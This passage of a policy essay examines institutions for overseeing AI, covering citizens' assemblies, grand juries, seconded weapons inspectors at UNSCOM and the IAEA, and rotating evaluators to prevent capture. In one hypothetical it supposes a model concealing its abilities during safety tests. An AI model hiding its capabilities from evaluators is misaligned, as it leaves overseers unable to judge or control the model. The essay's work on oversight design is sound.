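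California's consultation was much larger but looser. Engaged California's *What we heard* describes surveys and live discussions, after which the state decides what to do with the ideas. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that participants most strongly supported making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state chose people for the live discussions by lot, but only from those who had volunteered (the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* explains how to sign up), so the draw lacked the protection against packing that random invitations give.

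Participants in the November 2025 forum made the kind of conditional judgements an overseer needs. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL), reports that people favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the October poll, which covered algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare, not generative AI. The poll compared participants with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

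In a smaller British exercise in 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days considering a more technical question, whether AI systems should be accurate or explainable when they can't be both. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that most jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but wanted explanations more when a system screened job applicants or offenders. The jurors could follow a technical trade-off and see that the answer depended on the use. But the organisers had told them how accurate each system was, whereas the accuracy of a frontier model is often in dispute.

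In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. No other exercise affected a model as directly, but this one did not use an assembly. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. In January 2026, however, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had written with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. The company was free to stop using public input after one exercise.

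### Citizens who oversee a government

Grand juries in California have a more demanding job than any of these forums. Besides their better-known role in criminal cases, they investigate counties, cities and local agencies. Every county must have one each year, usually with 19 members who serve for a year. Judges typically interview volunteers and compile a list of candidates, from which the jurors are drawn by lot. The jurors choose their own subjects, inspect records, call witnesses and can hire experts. At least 12 of the 19 must approve a report. The local body must then respond to every finding and recommendation, normally within 90 days, and explain any refusal.

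Grand jurors can't force an agency to change anything, and evidence of how much their reports achieve is mostly anecdotal. Still, they show that laypeople can plan an investigation and keep it secret for months. Few people with jobs or small children can spare most of a year for a token daily payment, so jurors tend to be older and better off than other county residents. The judges' interviews also bring back some of the discretion that a lottery is supposed to remove.

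East Belgium, a German-speaking region of fewer than 80,000 people, has made citizens' deliberation permanent. Its parliament set up a Citizens' Council in 2019 with 24 members who serve for 18 months. Eight are replaced every six months, so two-thirds of the council always has some experience. The first council had one member from each of the six parties in parliament, six people from an earlier citizens' forum and 12 drawn from the public. Later members are drawn by lot from people who have sat in one of the region's citizens' assemblies.

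The council chooses the subjects, calls separate assemblies of 25 to 50 residents to write policy recommendations on them, and then tracks what politicians do with the results. Parliament and the government must discuss the recommendations with the assembly and give reasons when they reject one. Assemblies have covered issues including nursing care, inclusive schooling and housing.

Both bodies watch public authorities rather than companies, and AI oversight could do the same. A lay council in the EU could choose which of the AI Office's decisions to examine each year and check whether the Office had done what it promised. The council would not have to test models. It could learn from California's juries how to work in confidence, and from the East Belgian arrangement how to address a weakness of one-off assemblies, which dissolve before anyone acts on their advice.

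### Framing the question, picking the experts, writing the summary

Organisers can steer an assembly through the questions they set before its members meet, as Meta's forums show. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that in October 2024 participants considered "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", which presupposes that agents should do so. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists as guiding questions how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A company may reasonably ask customers about its product plans, but these questions give members no chance to say that a product should not exist, and the company can still describe the result as public guidance.

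Democracy Technologies, an online magazine, calls the Meta collaboration the first deliberative poll that a private company started to gather opinions on its own products. Stanford ran the process. Each session lasted about three hours, with participants meeting in groups of roughly 8 to 12 before putting questions to six AI experts. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* stresses that these were competing experts. For the 2025 forum, outside academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. These safeguards are worthwhile, but they start after someone has chosen the question.

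Experts can also steer members without meaning to. Ter-Minassian, drawing on a study by Gaborit and colleagues, describes French members who felt that experts were directing the discussion, especially when advice went against what the members wanted. Some of those experts may have been correctly telling members that an idea wouldn't work, which is hard for an outsider to distinguish from steering. Activists also lobbied members near the venue. They raised subjects the convention had overlooked, but a company could lobby members in the same way.

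Summarising is the last stage at which an assembly's message can be changed. California used a large language model to find themes in residents' comments and to help sort and combine them for the final report, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. This is quick, but Landemore warns that such models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models tended to narrow the range of human moral views. A frontier AI company also has a conflict of interest if its model summarises what the public thinks of such companies.

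Existing bodies suggest several safeguards:

- Oregon's panellists wrote their own statement, so no official had to interpret what they meant.
- East Belgium's council, not the government, has the final choice of subject.
- California's *AB 2103* (2026), a bill to put the state's programme on a legal footing, would give the legislature a part in choosing topics and restrict how outside funders can take part.
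- Publishing the briefing and the raw comments would let critics check what the organisers left out.

None of these proves that a result was free of steering. Control groups don't either, because they show that opinions changed but not whether a slanted briefing caused the change. A better test would give two randomly drawn panels the same question but different organisers and experts. If the panels reached very different conclusions, the regulator should trust neither until it understood why.

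Organisers could have a lot of influence over a citizens' council even if the draw is honest, as a June 2026 proposal shows. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, select three constitutions for AI models. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. Council members would first spend three months learning from material compiled by government and industry experts. CAISI, which is part of a department the president controls, would probably vet this material and would also analyse the candidate constitutions. Companies could enter their own constitutions, while members of the public would need 100,000 signatures to enter theirs. The task suits laypeople because it is largely about values, but the council would need its own staff and the right to call critics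 of both the companies and CAISI as witnesses.

### Setting values first and reviewing conduct later

Under a proposal published in August 2026, citizens' assemblies would say what society values and how much risk it will accept, and would later review whether institutions acted legitimately by those standards. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that work needs speed and expertise, and because sharing the evidence with an assembly could be dangerous. Officials would run the emergency response, within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance.

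The evidence on lay competence mostly supports this division. The Irish assemblies dealt well with a moral question, the British juries dealt well with a trade-off whose facts were settled, and California's grand juries routinely review past conduct. No comparable evidence shows that laypeople can diagnose a fault in a complex system within days. Ter-Minassian sets out the wider case for expert leadership, which is that consensus can't establish scientific truth and that AI develops faster than the public can deliberate.

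An assembly can also give regulators guidance on trade-offs that opinion polls can't. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. A regulator can learn very little from that result about how strict to be. An assembly could discuss how long a delay people would accept to reduce a particular risk, and whether the answer changes if the model would also help find new medicines.

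Values and facts are harder to separate than the argument implies. Suppose an assembly rules that no model may raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than one in a million. Someone then has to estimate how much each model raises it, and because these estimates are so uncertain, whoever makes them largely decides which models are allowed. Assemblies would do better to set standards closer to what testers can observe. For example, they might allow a model's release only after two independent teams have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

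Secrecy is also a problem for later review, because a panel can't judge whether officials were right to ignore a warning unless it learns what the warning was. A few members could see the evidence under a duty of confidence, as grand jurors do, and tell the others whether the public account is fair. Those members would be obvious targets for pressure, so they should be chosen by another draw shortly before they start.

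Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) want citizens to have a bigger role. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, they compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone does best by cooperating but gives up if they expect somebody else to break away. They argue that companies and governments would slow down if they could verify that rivals were doing the same and had a witness all sides believed. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and judge models against the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

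Somebody other than the companies should set the thresholds, and the tests can still be left to specialists. It is less clear that a lottery would make an assembly credible in both Washington and Beijing. Each government would want to know who had organised the draw in the other country, and whether members could speak freely when they went home.

### If a lay majority had to rule on a release

Suppose a law went further and let 45 randomly chosen residents decide by majority whether a company may release a model. In the simplest case, members are all equally likely to be right and make mistakes independently. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 91 percent of the time. If that chance is 40 percent, because the evidence is misleading or too hard to understand, the majority is right 9 percent of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which uses the same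 formula as the earlier calculation about compromised members. In practice, members who hear the same briefing will tend to make the same mistakes, so a large panel gives less protection than the 91 percent figure suggests.

How well the panel would do depends heavily on the dispute. If all the testers agree that a model makes fraud easier and also gives good medical advice in places with few doctors, the remaining question is whether the benefit justifies the harm. On that question, 45 residents have as good a claim to decide as a minister does.

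If the testers disagreed about whether the model concealed its abilities during the tests, members would have to decide between two technical readings of the same records. Many would probably side with the expert who seemed more confident or had the more impressive job. Judging by the negligence trials, such doubts would often help the company. The law could counter this by requiring the company to prove its case, so that an undecided member has to vote against release. This would make members' mistakes more cautious, though it would not help them read the evidence better. People who think delay is the greater danger would object to that caution.

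A lay vote makes least sense when the evidence describes how to build a weapon. Officials could not safely show it to 45 people, so the panel would vote on a summary the officials had written. The officials would in effect decide, and the panel's vote would make their decision look more democratic than it was. Lay votes are nearly as unsuitable in emergencies. When the US government made Anthropic disable two models in June 2026, no assembly could have met and learned the subject in the time available. An assembly could, however, have examined afterwards whether officials had treated the company as they would have treated its competitors.

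For most releases, specialists should report what the model can do and publish their disagreements, while a lay panel sets the acceptable level of risk beforehand and reviews decisions later. The panel should review more than the releases that went wrong, because people who know about a disaster tend to think the warning signs were obvious. If organisers also drew past decisions by lot, including approvals that caused no trouble and agency decisions not to run a test, the panel would see leniency that had gone unnoticed, which is the kind a company has most reason to seek.

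## Staff lent by governments to international bodies

Lay panels can set limits and review decisions, but specialists still have to examine the models. Many of the specialists outside AI companies are government employees, and an international body can borrow them through secondment, in which an employer lends someone to another body for a fixed time and expects them back afterwards. Seconded staff don't depend on an AI company for their salary, but they do depend on a government, which may have its own interest in what they find.

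### How governments lend inspectors

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) relied on secondment for most of its work. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), written by the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, describes how the lending worked:

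1. UNSCOM asked certain governments for people with the skills it needed, and each government decided whom to release. Most inspectors came from national defence laboratories or had advised their governments in disarmament talks.
2. The home government kept paying the expert's salary, while UNSCOM paid for travel and daily expenses.
3. In Iraq the expert worked under a chief inspector, whom UNSCOM's executive chairman had appointed.
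4. After the tour, the expert went back to the old job. The home government then decided whether UNSCOM could have that person again.

An expert lent by a government has two bosses. UNSCOM gave the orders, but the expert's government controlled their salary and next promotion. UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes hard to show that lent staff answered only to the commission.

International civil servants have one employer. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government and obliges governments not to try to influence them. The UN also pays them, so a government can't stop their salary. Despite these protections, during the Cold War the Soviet Union let its nationals join the UN secretariat only for fixed periods, took part of their UN pay, and decided when they came home.

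### What UNSCOM gained, and what it depended on

UNSCOM was able to start work quickly because it borrowed staff from governments. It sent its first chemical weapons team to Iraq in June 1991, about two months after the Security Council created it, although there had never been an international inspectorate for chemical or biological weapons. Very few people had practical experience of producing such weapons in bulk, and they came from a handful of countries. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, many governments offered their best experts in the early years.

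The quality of inspectors declined because governments became more inclined to send less experienced people. A small core of inspectors returned repeatedly, but most took part in only one or two inspections, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites that their predecessors already knew.

Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman from 1993, was on loan from the US State Department. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), he describes himself as a link to the US government who could tell the chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, what a signal from Washington really meant. This was useful because UNSCOM was small and needed American spy planes and equipment. But Duelfer answered "I had a divided mind on this" when the interviewer asked whether "we" meant the Americans or UNSCOM.

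He also reports that UNSCOM planned an intrusive inspection for November 1995 that depended on American help. The help did not arrive as promised, so UNSCOM cancelled the inspection, partly to send Washington a message, and did not carry it out until March 1996. A government can therefore slow an inspectorate down without giving any inspector an improper order.

A lack of the right specialists also caused trouble. UNSCOM had no full-time biologist until 1994, which Duelfer blames on UNSCOM itself. Once it had biologists, they noticed that Iraq had imported tons of the material used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme.

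### What is known about the spying

Iraq accused UNSCOM of working for American intelligence, and the evidence for this varies in strength. The US government confirmed in January 1999 that it had helped UNSCOM eavesdrop on Iraqi radio traffic. UNSCOM's leaders knew about that operation, which was meant to uncover how Iraq was hiding its weapons. Ekeus also said that American team leaders had reported their findings directly to Washington in 1991, and that he had stopped this.

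A more damaging allegation came in March 1999, when Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that American intelligence had also used UNSCOM without telling its chairmen. In 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. American technicians built the stations, and according to Gellman they hid antennas inside to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications, which UNSCOM had no use for. The main designer was a military intelligence operative, and at least two other technicians on loan worked for the CIA.

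A government that can recall the staff it lends can remove someone who asks awkward questions. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the designer over how little the designer disclosed, and the US government eventually recalled the colonel. Gellman does not say that the clashes were the reason.

Gellman relied on documents and on officials he did not name. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. But in 2002, according to BBC News, Ekeus told Swedish radio that the United States had tried to learn how Iraq's security services worked and where Saddam Hussein was. Åke Sellström, a former inspector, said that some colleagues had probably spied for their governments. According to the NZ Herald, he told Swedish television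 that one had copied too many documents and others had visited their embassies at night. The secret channel probably existed, but no government has publicly confirmed it.

Even by Gellman's account, only a few technicians were spies, while governments had 112 people on loan to UNSCOM in late 1996. The technicians were able to spy because lent equipment usually came with operators from the same country, and nobody at UNSCOM could easily check what those operators had installed.

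The spying was only one cause of UNSCOM's collapse, but it made a self-serving Iraqi complaint partly true. Iraq had its own reasons to obstruct UNSCOM, and had admitted in 1995 that it had tried to hide weapons and documents. It expelled American inspectors in November 1997 and ended cooperation a year later. No UN weapons inspector worked in Iraq on chemical, biological or missile programmes for almost four years after December 1998.

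### What changed when the UN hired its own inspectors

A UN panel then recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under another Swede, Hans Blix. Under UNMOVIC's organisational plan (UN, 2000), most staff would be UN employees bound by Article 100. UNMOVIC could use experts paid by governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

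| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid most inspectors | Their governments | The UN |
| Training before a mission | Usually a few days to a week | Several weeks |
| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly bought by UNMOVIC |
| Testing of samples | Laboratories of member states | Its own screening laboratory, plus a network of others |
| Intelligence | Selected staff dealt with national authorities | Governments could supply it but get none back |

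Many experienced staff left during the change. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced people. The new contracts were only part of the reason, since inspections had been suspended for more than a year and some staff would have gone home anyway.

UNMOVIC filled part of the gap with a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries, whom it trained in advance and put on short UN contracts when it needed them. The roster later grew to 383 people, according to the Arms Control Association. Experienced staff were still scarce, and once inspections resumed in November 2002, the division that ran them and the division that analysed the results competed for the same few veterans. Unlike UNSCOM, UNMOVIC also had more than two years to prepare.

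UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in under four months. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no evidence that Iraq had revived its chemical or biological programmes, while the American and British governments insisted that Iraq had such weapons. The US-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles either. This is good evidence that UNMOVIC could resist its most powerful members, although we can't tell from one case how much was due to UN contracts and how much to Blix's stubbornness. UNSCOM's lent experts had also done their main job well. UNMOVIC credits the earlier inspections with destroying large amounts of chemical weapons and with deterring Iraq from starting again.

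### Why the UN stopped taking free staff

The dispute over free staff went well beyond Iraq. In October 1996 the UN had 442 people on loan outside its traditional schemes for trainees and technical aid. The UN's *Summary record of the 50th meeting* (1997) lists the main groups as 141 in peacekeeping, 112 at UNSCOM, 87 at the war crimes tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, and 64 in humanitarian affairs.

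Tanzania, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, objected to a system that only rich countries could afford, though it did not question the integrity of the people on loan. In one count at the tribunals, only one of 63 lent staff came from the group's 132 members. Developing countries had supplied thousands of peacekeeping troops but few of the lent officers who planned the missions. Tanzania also complained that some governments pressed hardest for a smaller UN budget and then saw little wrong with lending staff to fill the gap. Such a government gains more say over who does the work while paying less into the common budget.

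The European Union defended the practice of governments lending staff. The tribunals had been slow to recruit, and the Secretary-General had reported that their prosecutors could not have achieved what they had without investigators and lawyers on loan. The EU also wanted UNSCOM to remain free to rely on such staff.

The General Assembly sided mostly with the critics. According to the official summary of its *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), it decided in September 1997 that the UN should not seek free staff to save money. It made two exceptions. The Secretary-General could still accept free staff for limited periods of very specialised work that nobody in the UN could do, or for urgent help with a new task until the Assembly had agreed a budget for it.

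The UN took time to stop using staff lent by governments. *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) counted 204 lent staff that November, 130 in peacekeeping, and set the end of 1999 as the deadline for phasing them out. The Secretary-General warned that removing them all at once would seriously endanger the peacekeeping department's work. UNSCOM was not on the list of affected offices, and in 1998 it still had more than 40 lent experts in a headquarters staff of just over 60.

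### How a state can reject an inspector

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, employs its own inspectors, but governments influence who inspects them because each state can reject individuals. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA sends a state the name, nationality and qualifications of each inspector it proposes, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also object at any later time without giving a reason. The IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its governing board.

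Iran used this right in September 2023 to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors, who made up about a third of the core group working in Iran. The IAEA (2023) said they were among its most experienced and had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. Iran called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain (Al-Monitor, *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion*, 2023). A diplomat in Vienna said Iran had removed every French and German inspector from a team that already had no Americans or Britons (Dawn, *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors*, 2023). The IAEA admitted that its agreement with Iran formally permitted the withdrawal. Two months later its head, Rafael Grossi, called the withdrawal a "very serious blow" to the agency's work (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023).

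Iran rejected these inspectors to punish the French and German governments, even though the inspectors worked for the IAEA. Working for an international body protects inspectors from their own government but not from the one they inspect. The right to reject inspectors also lets the inspected state remove those who know most and present this as a dispute about nationality.

Some right to refuse inspectors is hard to avoid, since few countries would admit people they believed were spies. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this right by barring a state from removing anyone from an inspection team after the state has been notified of the inspection. An AI agreement could copy that rule and cap the number of refusals a state may make each year.

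### Whose side seconded officials take

The best survey evidence on divided loyalty comes from the European Commission, which borrows officials from national governments as "seconded national experts". Their employers at home usually keep paying them, and the Commission adds an allowance. Its rules forbid them to take instructions from their governments. Suvarierol and van den Berg describe these experts as having to balance national and European interests every day.

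Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors*, surveyed about 400 national experts lent to the European Commission and concluded that most were probably fairly independent of their governments. In a summary for a general audience, Trondal and colleagues add that the experts felt more attached to the Commission when it treated them like permanent staff. A borrowing body can easily do this, for example by giving lent staff the same files, meetings and duties as everyone else.

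Murdoch, Trondal and Geys also report in *Representative bureaucracy* that experts were more likely to see themselves as representing their government if they came from a country that wanted to keep power at the national level. Staff from states that dislike being inspected may therefore be the least loyal to an inspectorate, though it needs their loyalty most.

Surveys record what people say about their loyalties, and someone secretly working for a government would be unlikely to admit it. The technicians in Gellman's story would presumably have said they were loyal to UNSCOM. A stronger test would compare decisions, as the research on patent examiners did, to see whether lent officials treated their own country's companies more leniently. The Commission's experts also mostly draft and advise under permanent officials, and few of them ever hold a secret that their government badly wants.

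### Government nominees and exchanges in AI

International AI bodies have so far used government nominees mainly as advisers. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on the risks of advanced AI, at a summit in Britain in 2023. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The nominees commented on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, and the independent experts who wrote it decided what it said. A nominee could argue against a finding and could not veto it. (Members of the UN's scientific panel, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity.)

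Government nominees for the International AI Safety Report were not always independent of industry. Singapore's nominee came from a public regulator, but Japan's worked for Sony. Governments can also decline to back the report. According to TIME, the United States did so for the second edition in February 2026, but it was still published. This arrangement withstands political pressure well because the report can be published without the nominees' consent. It would suit an inspectorate less well, because inspectors have to do the work themselves.

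When the British and American national AI institutes agreed to cooperate in April 2024, they said they would explore exchanging staff. Britain's agreement with Canada the following month provided for secondments. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. None of the three governments appears to have published how many staff have moved. Such exchanges spread skills between institutes, but either government can end them.

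Proposals for an international AI inspectorate tend to say more about what inspectors would check than about who would employ them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that the world would need something like the IAEA to watch for unsafe AI projects. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar suggestion at a summit in New Delhi a year later. Neither settled who would employ the staff, and the IAEA's history shows that employing them directly would not be enough to resist capture.

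The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. Its organisers wanted an impartial technical body to verify compliance and thought the network of national AI institutes could help. The institutes have the skills and could start quickly, much as defence laboratories did for UNSCOM. But their staff work for governments, so the body would have the same weakness as UNSCOM unless it hired them as its own employees.

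In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and verify that members complied. Each government would be letting inspectors into data centres that its rival would like to see, so it would want to know who paid the inspectors and where they would work next.

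### When to borrow staff

Secondment is most useful at the start, when an inspectorate has a mandate but no budget or staff, and for rare skills that it can't hire. The General Assembly's two exceptions describe those cases well, and an AI body could adopt them almost unchanged. Secondment also helps with recruitment. An evaluator at a national institute may accept two years abroad if their old job is held for them, but might not give up a secure career for a fixed-term contract with a new organisation.

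Staff lent by governments are only partly independent of AI companies, because evaluators move between government institutes and frontier companies. Their governments may also want a national company to do well, much as US state bank supervisors seem to have wanted to protect local jobs. For example, a British official lent to an AI inspectorate is not paid by Google DeepMind, but still works for a government that is proud to have the company in London.

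Only a few countries have institutes that can test frontier models, so an AI inspectorate that relied on staff lent by governments would repeat the imbalance that Tanzania complained about. Most inspectors would come from the AI companies' home governments, and almost none from countries that only use the models. A common budget would allow the inspectorate to train people from those other countries, as UNMOVIC did for its roster.

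Spying would be a bigger danger in AI than it was in Iraq. An inspector with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could in principle copy the entire product. Companies and governments know this and would refuse access on plausible suspicion alone. The inspectorate should therefore employ everyone who handles weights or confidential code and own the computers and monitoring tools they use. Lent experts could still design tests, train inspectors and help interpret results that reveal nothing a rival could use.

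A body that borrows staff for sensitive work can reduce the lending government's influence over them. It could pay their salaries itself, publish which government each person came from, and require the government to give written reasons for recalling anyone early. It should also offer good people permanent jobs. UNMOVIC made UNSCOM's lent staff apply for their own jobs after a long gap, when most had already left. An AI inspectorate could instead set a date, perhaps two years after it opens, by which every lent inspector must either join its staff or go home. How long those who join should stay is a separate problem, which the chemical weapons inspectorate addresses by limiting years of service.

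## Length of term, staggering and rotation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones, rarely employs anyone for more than seven years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, and US rules require the partner who leads a public company's audit to hand over the role after five years. One reason for such limits is the belief that overseers become easier to influence the longer they deal with the same company or state. Game theory and laboratory experiments give that belief some support, but the best evidence from real overseers, which comes from auditing, mostly does not support it.

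### Why a corrupt deal needs a future

Suppose an evaluator agrees to word findings about a company's models gently in return for research money and early access. The company could accept a gentle report and give nothing back, or the evaluator could take the money and then make their name with a harsh report. No court will enforce the deal, so each side keeps its word only because it expects more favours later.

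Game theorists describe this with four quantities. Let s be what the deal is worth to one side in each future period, and g the one-off gain from cheating, after which the deal is over. The discount factor δ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next period, and q is the chance that the evaluator is still in the post next period. Someone who keeps the deal going can expect sδq from the next period, s(δq)² from the one after, and so on. These add up to sδq/(1 − δq), so the deal survives only if, for both sides,

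sδq / (1 − δq) ≥ g

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Take s = 1, g = 3 and δ = 0.95:

| Chance of staying each period (q) | Expected stay in periods, counting the current one | Value of future dealings | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 5.9 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.5 | No |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.9 | No |

The deal breaks down once q falls below about 0.79, an expected stay of under five periods. If the company can offer twice as much each period (s = 2), the limit drops to about 0.63, or under three periods. An oversight body therefore has to rotate its members faster to get the same protection from a company that can offer more.

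How many years five periods last depends on how often the two sides can do each other a favour. If they can do so only at a yearly audit, five periods last five years. For an evaluator who reports on four model releases a year, they last 15 months, so a limit copied from nuclear inspection could be far too long for AI.

In the formula, members leave at random, but under a fixed term both sides know in advance which period is the last. In theory, this should destroy the deal, because neither side has a reason to keep it in the last period, so neither has a reason to keep it in the period before, and so on back to the start. People in experiments don't reason this way and usually cooperate until shortly before the end.

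Rotation also fails if the company's reputation outlasts an evaluator's term. Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed in the 1990s that strangers who meet at random can sustain cooperation if one act of cheating sets off others throughout the group. A company known for rewarding friendly evaluators might therefore not need to know the next one personally. The formula also leaves out the best-documented reward, a job after the evaluator's term. A company can give this reward once, when the evaluator leaves, and rotation makes evaluators leave more often.

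### Bribery games with and without rotation

Germany's federal government rotates staff in posts that are vulnerable to corruption. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the bribes before and after, and governments usually introduce rotation just after a scandal, when people are already being careful. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. Participants playing companies could send money to participants playing officials, who could then make a decision that favoured the company but left the group as a whole worse off. In one version, pairs stayed together throughout, and in the other, the experimenter randomly re-paired participants every round. With rotation, bribes fell by almost half and harmful decisions by about two-thirds.

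Rotation helped in most later experiments, but in different ways. Christoph Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries were more likely to take a bribe and do nothing for it when it came from a stranger. German participants who played companies expected this, and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, removed that risk by having officials commit to returning the favour. Rotation then made no difference to how many companies offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

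These games favour rotation in two ways. Officials change partners every round, far more often than any inspectorate could manage, and they need no knowledge of the company, so a newcomer decides as competently as a veteran. An AI evaluator who changed companies after every report, by contrast, would spend much of their time getting to know each new company.

Some customs services rotate officials between offices at regular intervals to curb corruption, which U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, cites estimates of as costing some developing countries 30 percent or more of their customs revenue. But rotation can let whoever assigns the posts sell them. In 1982 the political economist Robert Wade described how frequent transfers had become part of the corruption in southern India's irrigation system. Engineers paid for transfers to lucrative posts and then recovered the cost from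 farmers and contractors.

### What happened when auditors rotated

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so auditors have much the same conflict of interest as an evaluator who depends on an AI company for access. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress limited the lead partner on a public company's audit to five years in that role, though the audit firm can stay. Supporters expected new partners to bring a "fresh look" and find what their predecessors had missed or let pass.

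Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, tested this with confidential data from the US audit regulator. According to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade magazine for accountants, the data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. On average, Gipper and colleagues found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. After a rotation, auditors worked more hours for lower fees, and both changes reversed over the new partner's term.

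This study is the strongest evidence against the simple case for rotation, since it comes from professionals who had money at stake. But it doesn't rule out the theory. Every partner in the sample was already subject to the five-year limit, so the study can't show what partners would do in their fifteenth year with a client. The limit may also improve every year of a partner's work, because the partner knows that a successor will soon review the files.

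The new partner also has little reason to embarrass a colleague and works for the same firm, which wants to keep the client. If the client's influence comes mainly from the fees it pays the firm, changing the partner doesn't remove that influence. A 2017 version of the research, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, also looked at companies that changed audit firm and at partners who left early. Those changes were more disruptive than the compulsory rotations and more likely to be accompanied by changes in audit quality. This doesn't prove that a new firm does better work, because companies don't change auditors at random and may do so after a quarrel over the accounts.

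Audit firms reduced the disruption by "shadowing", or preparing for a change of lead partner before it happened. This takes few resources, and an AI body could copy it by having a new evaluator work alongside the old one for a release or two. However, the newcomer may pick up the old evaluator's habits along with the knowledge.

### Limits for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

Resident inspectors work at US nuclear plants every day, with an office on the site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited them to seven years at one plant. Inspectors can then work at other sites, so the commission keeps their general knowledge of reactors and loses only their familiarity with one plant. The commission also sends managers to watch how residents deal with the operator, and has residents spend some time inspecting other plants.

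No study has compared residents in their first and seventh years, as the audit research did for partners, so nobody knows whether seven years is the right limit. But a gap between inspectors is dangerous, because even an inspector who has grown too friendly with the operator may still notice a leak. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. When the commission reviewed how its own oversight had missed this, it listed gaps in resident staffing at the plant among the weaknesses.

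The OPCW's rule is harsher because it ends a person's employment altogether. Member states decided in 1999 that the OPCW should not be a career organisation. Staff get an initial contract of up to three years, which the organisation can extend to a total of seven. The rule was only partly meant to prevent capture. A steady flow of vacancies also lets more countries place their nationals and stops a permanent bureaucracy from forming.

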